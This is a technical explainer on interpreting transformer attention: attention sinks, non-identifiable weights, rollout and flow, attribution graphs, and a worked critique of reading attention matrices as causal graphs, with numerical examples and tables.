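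How badly sinks distort a heatmap also depends on the model. Park and colleagues found that the first token's weight exceeds 0.3 in 86 to 90% of heads in Llama 3 models, but in almost none in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, whose designs weaken sinks. In masked diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, sinks shift between passes. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that blocking the largest sinks in these models does little harm.

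### Identical weights with different effects

Even all the attention weights and value vectors together would not determine how much a token matters to the model's answer, because later layers also shape that answer. In *Beyond Correlation*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a version of this for a single head. They measure a token's importance by setting its vector to zero and recording how much the log probability of a fixed answer changes. They prove that for any input with a nonzero token vector of more than one dimension, there are two networks with identical attention weights in which that token's importance differs.

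The construction is short. Both networks have all queries and keys set to zero, so every score is 0 and each of the L tokens gets a weight of 1/L. Each network then takes the dot product of the averaged vector with a readout vector w, adds a constant and turns the result into a probability. The constant is large enough that both networks predict the same answer. They differ only in w:

- Network A has a w at right angles to vᵢ.
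- Network B has w = vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖², which points along vᵢ.

Suppose there are two tokens and vᵢ = (2, 0), with w = (0, 1) in network A and w = (0.5, 0) in network B. The keys are zero, so both attention weights are 1/2 in each network and stay there when vᵢ changes. Replacing vᵢ with zero therefore subtracts (1, 0) from the average in both networks. The average's dot product with w falls by 0.5 in B but doesn't change in A, so the token affects the answer only in B.

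The two networks also have the same value vectors, so their heatmaps of value lengths would also be identical. But the theorem only proves that such networks can be constructed. Attention might still track importance closely in trained models, and Zheng and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem doesn't show their own score to be better.

They tested that separately in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. For each of 200 questions, they zeroed 32 image tokens one at a time. The rank correlation between attention and the measured effect was 0.25, compared with 0.67 for their gradient-based score. Attention identified 40% of the eight most influential tokens, only modestly better than the 25% expected from guessing.

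Zeroing a token left it in the sequence, unlike deleting it, but the two interventions ranked tokens similarly (a correlation of 0.82). A bigger limitation is that Zheng and colleagues measured effects on the word the model favoured at its ninth layer, which matched its final prediction for only 64% of the questions. Zeroing tokens one at a time can also understate the importance of two image patches that show the same thing, because the model can still use the other patch.

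### Different weights with the same output

Conversely, very different weights can produce the same output. In the three-token example, the values are 0.1, 5 and −4.8, and weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an output of 0.1. Weights of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 give 0.01 + 2.25 − 2.16, which is also 0.1. Nobody could tell from the output alone whether the first token had 90% of the attention or 10%.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, show when this can happen. Let n be the number of tokens that a head can attend to and d the dimension of its value vectors. We want a list of adjustments u₁, …, uₙ, not all zero, that leaves the output unchanged when we add it to the weights:

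Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ = 0

This is a set of d equations in n unknowns, so it always has such a solution if n > d. The new weights must also sum to 1, which adds the equation Σⱼ uⱼ = 0 and changes the condition to n > d + 1. No weight may be negative, but softmax weights are always above zero, so they stay positive if the adjustments are small enough. In the example d is 1, which is why three tokens were needed. With the original two tokens, only the weights 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.59.

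Long texts easily meet the condition. BERT's heads have a value dimension of 64, so 66 tokens are enough. With 1,000 tokens, the weights can change in at least 935 independent directions without affecting the output. These changes may still have to be small. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights can hardly decrease, so any large change must take weight from that token, as in the example.

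Brunner and colleagues split BERT's attention weights into a part that has no effect on the output and a remainder, called effective attention. For inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, effective attention is identical to the original weights. Beyond that, the correlation between the two falls as the input gets longer. The peak of attention on the separator token in the middle layers is absent from effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths.

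Unlike ordinary attention weights, the entries of effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose entries do sum to 1. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects to the original definition and counts alternative weights only if the head's queries and keys could have produced them. This test is stricter because the scores for a whole text come from vectors with limited dimensions, so they can't form every possible pattern.

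Even when attention weights are non-identifiable from the output, each one correctly gives the effect of changing its token's value. Researchers can read the weights directly from the model, so they don't have to infer them from the output. Two sets of weights that produce the same output can also differ in how the output responds to an intervention. In the three-token example, adding 1 to the first token's value raises the output by 0.9 under one set of weights and by 0.1 under the other. The weights may still be a poor explanation of why the output is what it is.

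## Summing attention along paths through the layers

An attention weight in the last layer links positions in the network rather than words of the text. In a six-layer model, five layers have already added to the vector at the position of "animal" before the last layer attends to it, so that vector may contain information about "street", "tired" or any other word. A high weight on that position could pass on any of this information. A word can also affect the output even when the last layer gives its position no weight, because an earlier layer may already have copied its information elsewhere.

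In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a small six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a marker for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. A classifier computed the answer from the final vector of one extra token, so they compared these changes with that token's attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

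### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace a position in a higher layer back to the input tokens. The first, attention rollout, has three steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all the heads.
2. Average the result with the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. This stands for the residual connection, through which each token keeps its own vector.
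3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers together.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that each entry of the matrix product is a sum over paths, where the value of a path is found by multiplying the weights along it.

Take a model with two layers, two tokens and a causal mask, so that the first token attends only to itself. The second token's weights are (0.8, 0.2) in layer 1 and (0.3, 0.7) in layer 2. Averaging with the identity matrix turns these rows into (0.4, 0.6) and (0.15, 0.85). The second token's dependence on the first is then

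0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.15 + 0.34 = 0.49

The last layer alone would have given 0.3. Most of the 0.49 comes through the second token's own position, which received information about the first token in layer 1.

The second method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest possible flow from a position in a higher layer to an input token. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe also share its capacity. In the example, the path through the first position carries 0.15 and the path through the second carries 0.4, so the flow to the first token is 0.55. The flow to the second token is 0.6. The two flows add up to more than 1 because the method computes each separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available. Flow is never lower than rollout, since the amounts that rollout sends through the pipes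 fit within their capacities.

In the verb experiment, both methods matched the measured effects much better than raw attention did. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But this may not hold for other models. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) applied rollout to the attention weights of pre-trained BERT, also on grammatical agreement, and found a correlation of −0.10.

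Rollout also becomes less informative with depth. If the two layers in the example repeat until there are twelve, each pair leaves the second token with 0.51 of its previous share. After twelve layers the second token has 0.51⁶, or about 2%, and the first has 98%, because with a causal mask, weight that reaches the first token stays there. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods are biased towards early tokens in models with such a mask.

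Even without a mask, all rows of the rollout matrix approach the same profile when the layers mix tokens strongly enough, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) show in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. Rollout then shows which inputs get a lot of weight in general, but hardly distinguishes between output positions. In the transformers they trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements, the rows converged more with depth. They use rollout to describe how attention spreads through a network, and explicitly not as a causal explanation of the network's predictions.

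### What each path carries

Rollout assumes that a head passes on vectors unchanged. Elhage and colleagues derived the exact sum over paths for attention-only transformers with the attention weights held fixed. A head then adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼC to the vector of token i, where C = W_V W_O is the product of the head's value and output matrices. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream or goes through one of the heads. Multiplying out the layers gives one term per path, equal to the product of the attention weights along the path times the product of the matrices C.

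In the two-token example, with one head per layer and single numbers instead of vectors, four paths lead from the first token to the second:

| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Product of weights | Rollout | Effect if C = −1 in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token | Residual | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Residual | Attention to the first token | 0.3 | 0.075 | −0.3 |
| First token attends to itself | Attention to the first token | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.075 | −0.3 |
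| Attention to the first token | Second token attends to itself | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.14 | −0.56 |
| Sum | | 1.96 | 0.49 | −0.36 |

If C is 1 in both layers, raising the first token's input by 1 raises the second token's output by 1.96. Rollout gives 0.49, a quarter of this, because it halves everything in each of the two layers. If the head in layer 2 reverses the sign, the same increase lowers the output by 0.36, but rollout still gives 0.49.

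Real heads can shrink, rotate or reverse a vector. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads erase information by writing its negative into the residual stream. The equal split between attention and the residual connection is also arbitrary, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls it unjustified.

Rollout also leaves out two other parts of the network. Feed-forward layers transform each token's vector in a nonlinear way, and normalisation divides the vector by a number that depends on the vector itself. The exact path sum leaves these out too, so it is exact only for simplified models. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced Value Zeroing, which includes both because it measures the change in a whole layer's output. Multiplying Value Zeroing scores across layers, instead of attention weights, raised the correlation in BERT from −0.10 to 0.26.

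Finally, rollout gives the same result whichever output one wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this for image classifiers, where one rollout map would have to explain the evidence for every class. Some newer methods, such as *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), use rollout as only one component.

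### Changing where a head attends

The analysis so far has kept the attention weights fixed, but a token can also influence the output by changing those weights through the queries and keys.

Elhage and colleagues found that if a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the word "in" or "at" affects how strongly the head attends to "keep", but what the head copies depends only on "keep".

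In models with more than one layer, the output of one head can become part of the queries and keys of a later head. For example, if a prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and its next sentence breaks off after the word "Aunt", a language model should continue with "Sally". An early head copies "Aunt" to the next word's position, so the key at "Sally" includes the fact that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", a later head's query matches that key, so the head attends to "Sally" and copies it. Researchers call the later head an induction head.

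The first "Aunt" matters here mainly because it directs attention to "Sally". If we replaced it with "Uncle" but froze the attention weights, the later head would still attend to "Sally" and copy mostly the same information. A method that freezes the weights would therefore assign the first "Aunt" little influence, even though the mechanism depends on it.

In general, if an intervention changes both the weights and the values of a head, its output changes by

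Σⱼ aⱼΔvⱼ + Σⱼ Δaⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ ΔaⱼΔvⱼ

where Δ marks the change in each quantity. Frozen weights leave only the first sum. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 1, and all other values are 0. Changing an earlier word raises the value to 3 but lowers the weight to 0.1. The output falls from 0.9 to 0.3, whereas with frozen weights it would have risen to 2.7. Freezing the weights can thus give an effect with the wrong sign, even in a calculation that handles the values perfectly.

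Rollout multiplies attention weights along chains in which one head copies what another has copied. In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, these chains played little role. The important interaction, which rollout leaves out, was in induction heads, in which the first head changes where the second attends.

### Frozen patterns in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended the path sum to full language models. They replaced the feed-forward layers with a substitute network trained to reproduce those layers' outputs as a combination of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a word that starts with D. For a given prompt, they added a correction for the substitute's errors and froze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors.

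The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each contribution is a sum over all the paths through heads and residual connections, weighted as in Elhage and colleagues' formula. Drawing the contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used linear graphs of this kind earlier.

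To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in an 18-layer model and measured how other features responded. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. They kept the attention weights frozen in these experiments too, so the result doesn't show how much influence the graphs miss by leaving out changes in attention. They point out that, with frozen weights, the experiments are almost certain to confirm the direct arrows. The real test is whether the graphs correctly predict effects over several steps.

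They acknowledge that the graphs omit parts of the computation. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows almost no influence from "National", which they suspect acts mainly by changing attention. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has an arrow from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show why the model chose that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. They write that the graphs are "essentially useless" in such cases.

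Researchers still commonly freeze attention, treating it as constant, because the alternative is harder. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) both do this.

### Attributing the scores to features

Four months after the first graphs, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. An attention score is bilinear, as the matrix M showed earlier. If the vector at the attending position is a sum of features f₁, f₂, … and the vector at the attended position is a sum of features g₁, g₂, …, then, leaving aside the division by √d,

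score = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ M gₙᵀ

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. In practice, there are also terms for biases and for the part of each vector that the features do not capture.

Explaining a score is useful only if one knows which heads matter. Identifying them is difficult in the original graphs, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path has 13 options at each layer, so there are about 23 trillion combinations over 12 layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by computing features at every layer, so that each arrow spans a single layer and no path along it goes through more than one head, but the effects through feed-forward layers are then no longer linear.

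For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found that the heads that copy "Sally" attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features of "Sally" from the keys of these heads, without changing what the heads would copy, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is direct evidence that the features influenced the prediction by changing attention.

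A large attention weight can mean that two tokens match or that they clash, depending on the head. The same model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. The eigenvalues of M tend to be positive in the first group and negative in the second. Swapping yellow for red in the queries of these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

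The method explains attention scores but not how softmax turns them into weights. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) observes that some features of the attending token raise its scores for all positions about equally. Softmax cancels these contributions, so a large term in a score may have no effect on the weights. Contributions to a score also don't translate into fixed shares of a weight. If two tokens start with equal scores, raising one score by 2 increases its weight from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it by another 2 brings the weight only to 0.98. The same limit applies to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits scores into contributions from pairs of components of the query and key matrices.

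The number of heads is another obstacle. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, studied how GPT-2 produces "small" when prompted for the opposite of "large". More than forty heads were needed to account for 80% of the effect. They then retrained the model to use as few attention links as possible, which left 0.22% of the links active and barely changed its loss in predicting text. After retraining, five heads were enough, and features for "opposite" and "large" both affected the keys. The retrained model is easier to trace, but it may not work the way the original does.

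### Which sums equal a causal effect

Several of these sums do equal the effect of an intervention, provided that the right things stay fixed:

| Sum | Intervention whose effect it gives | What must stay fixed or hold |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Changing an input vector, up to a constant factor | Frozen weights, and layers that only add the average of the attended vectors, unchanged |
| Attention flow | None in general | – |
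| Exact path sum | Changing an input vector in an attention-only model without normalisation | Frozen weights |
| Arrow in an attribution graph | Removing one feature, as measured by the input to another | Frozen weights, normalisation divisors and outputs of all other features |
| All terms of one query feature in a score | Removing that feature from the query | The key and any normalisation divisors |

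No ordinary language model meets the conditions for rollout. The exact path sum and the arrows are causal effects only when attention is held fixed. They are suited to measuring what information a token passes on through a given attention pattern.

The total effect of changing a token also includes any changes in attention. Adding the score attributions to the path sum doesn't give this total, because softmax is nonlinear and the weights multiply the values. The reliable way to measure the total effect is to change the token and run the whole model again.

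When Kamath and colleagues froze all other heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads to get the same change in the prediction as they did without freezing. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start doing so and compensate. Experiments that freeze the other heads can therefore overstate how much the model depends on a particular head.

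These paths connect positions in a network, so even an exact sum over them is not a sum over paths in a causal graph of the things the tokens stand for.

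## The attention matrix as a sum over directed paths in a causal graph

Rohekar and colleagues interpret a single attention matrix, taken from one head in the last layer, as containing a sum over directed paths in a causal graph. Their proposal rests on a resemblance between an equation from causal inference and one from the transformer.

### Path sums in a linear causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and an outside input. The proposal uses a simple kind, in which every function is a weighted sum and the outside inputs are independent and normally distributed:

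X = GX + U

X contains the variables, and U contains the outside inputs. The entry of G in row i and column j is the direct effect of variable j on variable i. If the entry is zero, no arrow runs from j to i.

Subtracting GX from both sides gives (I − G)X = U, so X = (I − G)⁻¹U. If causes come before their effects in the list, G has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, and

(I − G)⁻¹ = I + G + G² + … + Gⁿ⁻¹

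As in rollout, multiplying matrices adds up paths. G² covers the two-step paths between variables, G³ the three-step paths, and so on. The series I + G + G² + … stops because a path through n variables has at most n − 1 steps, and its sum is (I − G)⁻¹. Each entry of (I − G)⁻¹ is therefore the total effect of one variable on another, summed over every directed path, as in Pearl's example of the drug and the aspirin.

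Take the chain 1 → 2 → 3, say rain, mud and dirty boots, with a weight of 0.5 on both arrows:

X₁ = U₁

X₂ = 0.5X₁ + U₂ = 0.5U₁ + U₂

X₃ = 0.5X₂ + U₃ = 0.25U₁ + 0.5U₂ + U₃

The path sums are 0.5 from rain to mud, 0.5 from mud to boots and 0.25 from rain to boots. Rain has no arrow to boots, so its total effect on them comes through mud.

### From path sums to attention weights

An attention head computes Z = AV, which has the same form as X = (I − G)⁻¹U. In the proposal, the value vectors V correspond to the outside inputs U, the head's outputs Z to the variables X, and the attention matrix A to the path sums (I − G)⁻¹. Each column of V holds one number per token and counts as one draw of U.

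The match is closest in models with a causal mask, because the mask makes A lower triangular, like (I − G)⁻¹. However, (I − G)⁻¹ has 1s on its diagonal, while the rows of A sum to 1. In their later paper on masked models, Rohekar and colleagues therefore divide each row of A by its diagonal entry, which is the token's attention weight on itself. If D is the diagonal matrix of these entries, they claim that D⁻¹A = (I − G)⁻¹.

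In the chain, the third row of path sums is (0.25, 0.5, 1). Scaled to sum to 1, it becomes (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), and the second row becomes (1/3, 2/3). Token 3's attention weight on token 1 is 1/7, although no arrow connects them directly. So even if the proposal is right, a nonzero cell in the heatmap doesn't imply an arrow between the two tokens.

To find the arrows, one divides each row by its diagonal entry and inverts the matrix. With three tokens, this comes down to

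direct effect of 1 on 3 = (total effect of 1 on 3) − (total effect of 1 on 2) × (total effect of 2 on 3)

For the chain, that is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, as it should be.

Suppose token 2 in a head has the weights (0.5, 0.5) and token 3 has (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Dividing each row by its diagonal entry gives (1, 1) and (0.2, 0.8, 1), so the direct effect of token 1 on token 3 is 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.6. A direct effect can therefore be negative even when all the attention weights are positive. Softmax produces only positive weights, so every earlier token has a positive total effect on every later one.

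### Paths between tokens and paths through layers

Each step of a path in attention rollout goes from one layer of the network to the next, whereas the proposal multiplies a single matrix G by itself, so all the steps lie within one layer. The head doesn't carry out these steps, because it computes every output at once from the value vectors. Token 1's contribution to token 3 therefore doesn't pass through token 2.

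Changing an outside input in the causal model corresponds to changing a value vector in the head, and with frozen weights the effects match, apart from the division by the diagonal. But setting X₂ by hand in the causal model also changes X₃, whereas overwriting token 2's output in the head leaves token 3's output unchanged, because the head never uses one output to compute another. The graph therefore doesn't describe the causal structure of the head's own computation, and any causal structure it does describe is that of the data.

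### Unmasked attention

In BERT, tokens attend in both directions, so A isn't triangular. Rohekar and colleagues compare covariance matrices instead. The covariance of the head's outputs is A C Aᵀ, where C is the covariance of the values. They set C to the identity matrix, which leaves AAᵀ. The causal model's covariance is MMᵀ, where M = (I − G)⁻¹Λ and Λ is a diagonal matrix that scales the outside inputs. They equate the two covariances and treat A as the counterpart of M.

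Equal covariances don't make the matrices equal, though. A can be M multiplied by any rotation or reflection. Here are two attention matrices for two tokens:

A = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]]

B = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.6, 0.4]]

In attention matrix A, each token attends mostly to itself, and in attention matrix B, each attends mostly to the other. Yet AAᵀ and BBᵀ are both [[0.68, 0.44], [0.44, 0.52]], so any method that uses only the covariance produces the same graph for both.

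Each entry of AAᵀ is the dot product of two rows of A, so two tokens count as correlated if they attend to the same tokens, whether or not they attend to each other. In effect, the method measures similarity between the tokens' attention patterns.

Masked attention doesn't have this problem, because a covariance matrix has only one lower-triangular factor with a positive diagonal. But the masked version assumes that causes come before their effects in the text, while the unmasked version assumes nothing about token order. "The yard was muddy because it had rained" violates the masked version's assumption, as does "Lung cancer is caused by smoking", an example from *C²DLM* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2025).

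### Attention-based causal discovery

Rohekar and colleagues don't read the arrows off by inverting the matrix. Their method, attention-based causal discovery or ABCD, applies a standard family of algorithms that infer graphs from conditional independence:

1. Run the text through the trained network once and take a head's attention matrix from the last layer.
2. Compute AAᵀ and turn it into correlations.
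3. Start with a graph that connects every pair of tokens, and remove the link between any two that are independent, either outright or once the values of some other tokens are known.
4. Work out the direction of the remaining links where the pattern of independence determines it.

Step 3 uses partial correlations, which measure how much two variables still vary together when others are held constant. In the chain, the correlation is about 0.45 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.49 between 2 and 3, and 0.22 between 1 and 3. The partial correlation of 1 and 3 given 2 is proportional to 0.22 − 0.45 × 0.49, which is zero apart from rounding, so the algorithm removes the link between 1 and 3.

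It can't determine the direction of the other two links, because the chain 3 → 2 → 1 and the fork 1 ← 2 → 3 have the same pattern of independence as the original chain. The output is therefore a class of graphs. Each end of a link is marked with an arrowhead, a tail or a circle, where a circle means that the data don't determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail. The notation can also show that two tokens may have a hidden common cause. In masked models, the assumed order rules out arrows from later to earlier tokens, which reduces the number of tests.

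In their later paper, Rohekar and colleagues assume that a separate set of causal models generates each sequence, with one model for each head in the last layer. If that layer has eight heads, a text would have eight causal graphs.

### Explaining sentiment and film recommendations

To test the graphs, Rohekar and colleagues used them to explain predictions. Their algorithm, CLEANN, learns a graph that includes the prediction and looks for a small set of tokens connected to the prediction. It tries single tokens first, then pairs, and so on. It removes each set from the input, reruns the network and stops at the first set whose removal changes the prediction.

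They compared CLEANN with two methods that use attention weights directly. Pure-Attention builds up a set by a hill-climbing search on the weights. Smart-Attention does the same but adds a token only if this narrows the gap between the original prediction and the runner-up. A BERT model classified film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative. The average size of the explaining sets, over 25,000 reviews per length, was:

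| Review length in tokens | Pure-Attention | Smart-Attention | CLEANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.52 | 3.62 | 2.82 |
| 30 | 8.88 | 4.63 | 3.48 |
| 40 | 12.71 | 6.03 | 3.58 |
| 60 | 13.14 | 6.41 | 3.53 |

CLEANN's sets hardly grow with review length beyond 30 tokens, while the other methods' sets continue to grow. For 60-token reviews, the standard deviation is 12.47 for Pure-Attention and 1.54 for CLEANN, so some of the gap probably comes from reviews on which the hill-climbing search did very badly.

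The difference was smaller in a test with BERT4Rec, a transformer that recommends films based on those a user has watched. CLEANN found a smaller set than Pure-Attention in about 25% of sessions and a larger one in 10%, so the two methods tied in roughly two thirds. In *CLEAR*, Nisimov, Rohekar and colleagues (2022) had tested an earlier version of the method on the same recommender and film data. That version's sets were smaller in about half of the sessions and larger in 8%.

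Both papers also examined which film the recommender ranked first after the explaining set was removed. With the graph-based method, the replacement tended to be a film that had ranked higher in the original top five than the replacement found with attention alone. This suggests that the removed films mainly affected the first recommendation rather than the whole list.

These results establish that removing a few tokens changes the prediction, which is a causal fact about the model. The evidence comes from removing the tokens and running the model again. The graph only determines which sets of tokens the algorithm tries and in what order. A graph with no causal meaning could also lead the algorithm to small sets if it tended to place influential tokens near the prediction.

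The comparison also changes two things at once, because CLEANN uses a graph instead of raw weights and tries many sets of each size, whereas hill climbing extends one set step by step. A fairer control would run CLEANN's search on sets ranked by attention weight, or on a graph learned from a shuffled attention matrix. In the graph's favour, the attention baseline in Nisimov and colleagues' test ran the recommender three times as often per session, so their method didn't win by trying more sets.

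Small sets are even weaker evidence about causes in the data. In one negative review, CLEANN picked out "bad" and "but". Each of the other methods chose "bad" and either "pizza" or "cinema". Rohekar and colleagues dismiss "pizza" and "cinema" as clearly irrelevant to the sentiment, but that is a reader's judgement about the review. The network may well have responded to "pizza", and if it did, an explanation of its prediction should include that word.

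### Finding a graph is no evidence of one

Every masked attention matrix with a nonzero diagonal yields a graph. Softmax weights are always positive, so D⁻¹A exists and inverting it gives a valid G. With three tokens, for example, the matrix has three free weights (one in the second row and two in the third), and the graph has three possible arrows. The inversion converts the weights into values for the arrows, so it would also work on a head with random queries and keys.

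Joshi and colleagues describe a quantity as identifiable if the evidence rules out other values for it. The existence of G does not rule out any alternatives, because any attention matrix would have produced it. Joshi and colleagues cite a similar case, in which automatic explanations of a model's features can score highly even on random structure.

In nearly every case, the exact G also connects all the tokens, because a missing arrow requires an exact equality such as 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5, which learned weights will practically never satisfy. ABCD gets sparser graphs only because it treats small partial correlations as zero. Checking whether those graphs correspond to anything requires an outside comparison, such as the later tests on Othello and chess.

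### What the values would have to be like

The step from A C Aᵀ to AAᵀ requires the values of different tokens to be uncorrelated and to have equal variance. Rohekar and colleagues justify this by the central limit theorem. Under that theorem, sums of many random quantities approach a normal distribution, but this doesn't make the values of different tokens uncorrelated.

Each column of V is the product of Y, the matrix whose rows are the tokens' input vectors, and one column of W_V. Even if the columns of W_V were independent random directions, the covariance of the values would be proportional to YYᵀ. This is a multiple of the identity matrix only if the input vectors have equal length and are orthogonal, which is unlikely for related words in a text.

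Attention sinks can cause large errors in the correlations ABCD computes. Suppose two tokens each give 0.9 of their attention to a sink and 0.1 to themselves, so their rows are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), with the tiny remaining weights rounded to zero. ABCD computes a correlation of 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. But if the sink's value vector is zero, each output is 0.1 times the token's own value, so the outputs are uncorrelated if those two values are uncorrelated.

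If the sink attends only to itself, the partial correlation of the two tokens given the sink is zero, so ABCD would link both tokens to the sink and not to each other. A marker at the start of the text, which contributes nothing to the head's output, would then look like a cause of everything after it. Han and colleagues accept that attention and causal graphs are related through covariance, but object that sinks create outliers that make attention harder to interpret. They correct for this by multiplying attention weights by the length of the value vectors. They also train the model's attention to follow a causal graph supplied by another language model, instead of relying on the structure the first model has already learned.

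Dividing by the diagonal makes the sink's apparent effect even larger. Each token gives itself a weight of 0.1, so the estimated effect of the sink on it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. But the size depends on the choice of scale. The 2023 version uses Λ to scale the inputs, not the outputs. For a masked matrix, this means dividing each column of A, rather than each row, by its diagonal entry. The sink's effect is then 0.9, and the direct effect of −0.6 in the earlier example becomes −0.3.

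Neither choice changes the signs of the arrows or which ones are missing. Rescaling a variable doesn't change its correlations. So dividing the rows by a small self-attention weight inflates the estimated effects but doesn't affect ABCD's independence tests.

### Why the last layer should contain the graph

Rohekar and colleagues use the last layer because tokens can't affect each other after it. In their account, earlier layers supply context through the values. But those layers also mix information between tokens. This tends to make the values correlated, which the derivation doesn't allow. A graph from the last layer also leaves out any influence that earlier layers passed on.

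*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) partly supports the choice of layer. It examines TabPFN v2, a 12-layer transformer that makes predictions from tables, on simulated data with known causes. Attention from the outcome to the table's columns reliably indicates the outcome's direct causes, but only in later layers, after an abrupt change at layer 4. Causal links among the columns appear only when a classifier combines the weights of all six heads. This fits poorly with the idea that each head contains its own causal graph, though columns in a table differ greatly from words in a sentence.

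### From vectors to the things they stand for

Rohekar and colleagues prove that the true causal graph of a text belongs to the class that ABCD returns. The proof assumes that a structural causal model generated each training text and that each token's output vector uniquely represents that token. They argue that training satisfies the second assumption if the model learns to recover every token from its own vector. They then treat the causal relations between tokens as also holding between their vectors.

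But a vector that can be used to recover "mud" may also contain information about "rain". Two such vectors can be dependent even when their tokens are independent, so recovering every token correctly doesn't guarantee that the two graphs match.

ABCD's correlations also come from variation within a single text, across the columns of V, which are different projections of the same tokens. A scientist who wanted to know whether rain and mud are correlated would instead compare many days. The proof assumes that dependence across projections matches dependence across situations in the world.

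Two further conditions are standard in this kind of causal discovery:

- The causal Markov condition: once all of a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything except its effects. In the chain, rain has no further bearing on the boots once we know about the mud.
- Faithfulness: every independence in the data follows from the graph. If rain also had a direct effect of −0.25 on the boots, it would cancel the 0.25 through the mud, and the two would look unrelated even though one causes the other.

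*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) notes that exact cancellation has measure zero in linear models with normally distributed noise, so randomly chosen edge weights would practically never produce it. Near-cancellation is a bigger problem in practice, because a test may miss the small dependence that remains. *seq2cause* (Math, 2026), a method for inferring causes from sequences of events, therefore assumes strong faithfulness, which requires real dependencies to exceed a threshold.

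Hidden common causes create another problem. Rohekar and colleagues write that if some causes are hidden, D⁻¹A equals (I − G)⁻¹ with the rows and columns of those causes removed. Suppose a hidden cause affects tokens 1 and 2, which don't affect each other. Removing its row and column leaves the identity matrix, so ABCD would treat the tokens as independent even though the hidden cause makes them correlated. The formula therefore seems to remove the correlation that would reveal a hidden cause.

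### Independence tests without a sample size

An independence test has to decide when a correlation is small enough to count as zero, and this normally depends on the number of observations. For masked models, Rohekar and colleagues use the Fisher z-transform with a significance level of 0.01. If r is the correlation or partial correlation, N the number of observations and k the number of variables held constant, the test computes

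z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(N − k − 3)

and declares two variables dependent if z is above 2.58 or below −2.58.

In a medical study, N would be the number of patients. An attention matrix has no obvious counterpart, and neither paper states what N is. Intel Labs' public code collection, *causality lab*, has the partial-correlation test in its usual form, which takes a dataset and a significance level. One could count each value dimension as an observation, which would make N 64 for a BERT head, but the attention matrix would be the same if the head had 10 value dimensions or 1,000.

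The choice can change the graph completely. This is how the test would treat the chain from rain to mud to boots:

| | N = 64 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and boots (r = 0.22) | z = 1.7, independent | z = 3.1, dependent |
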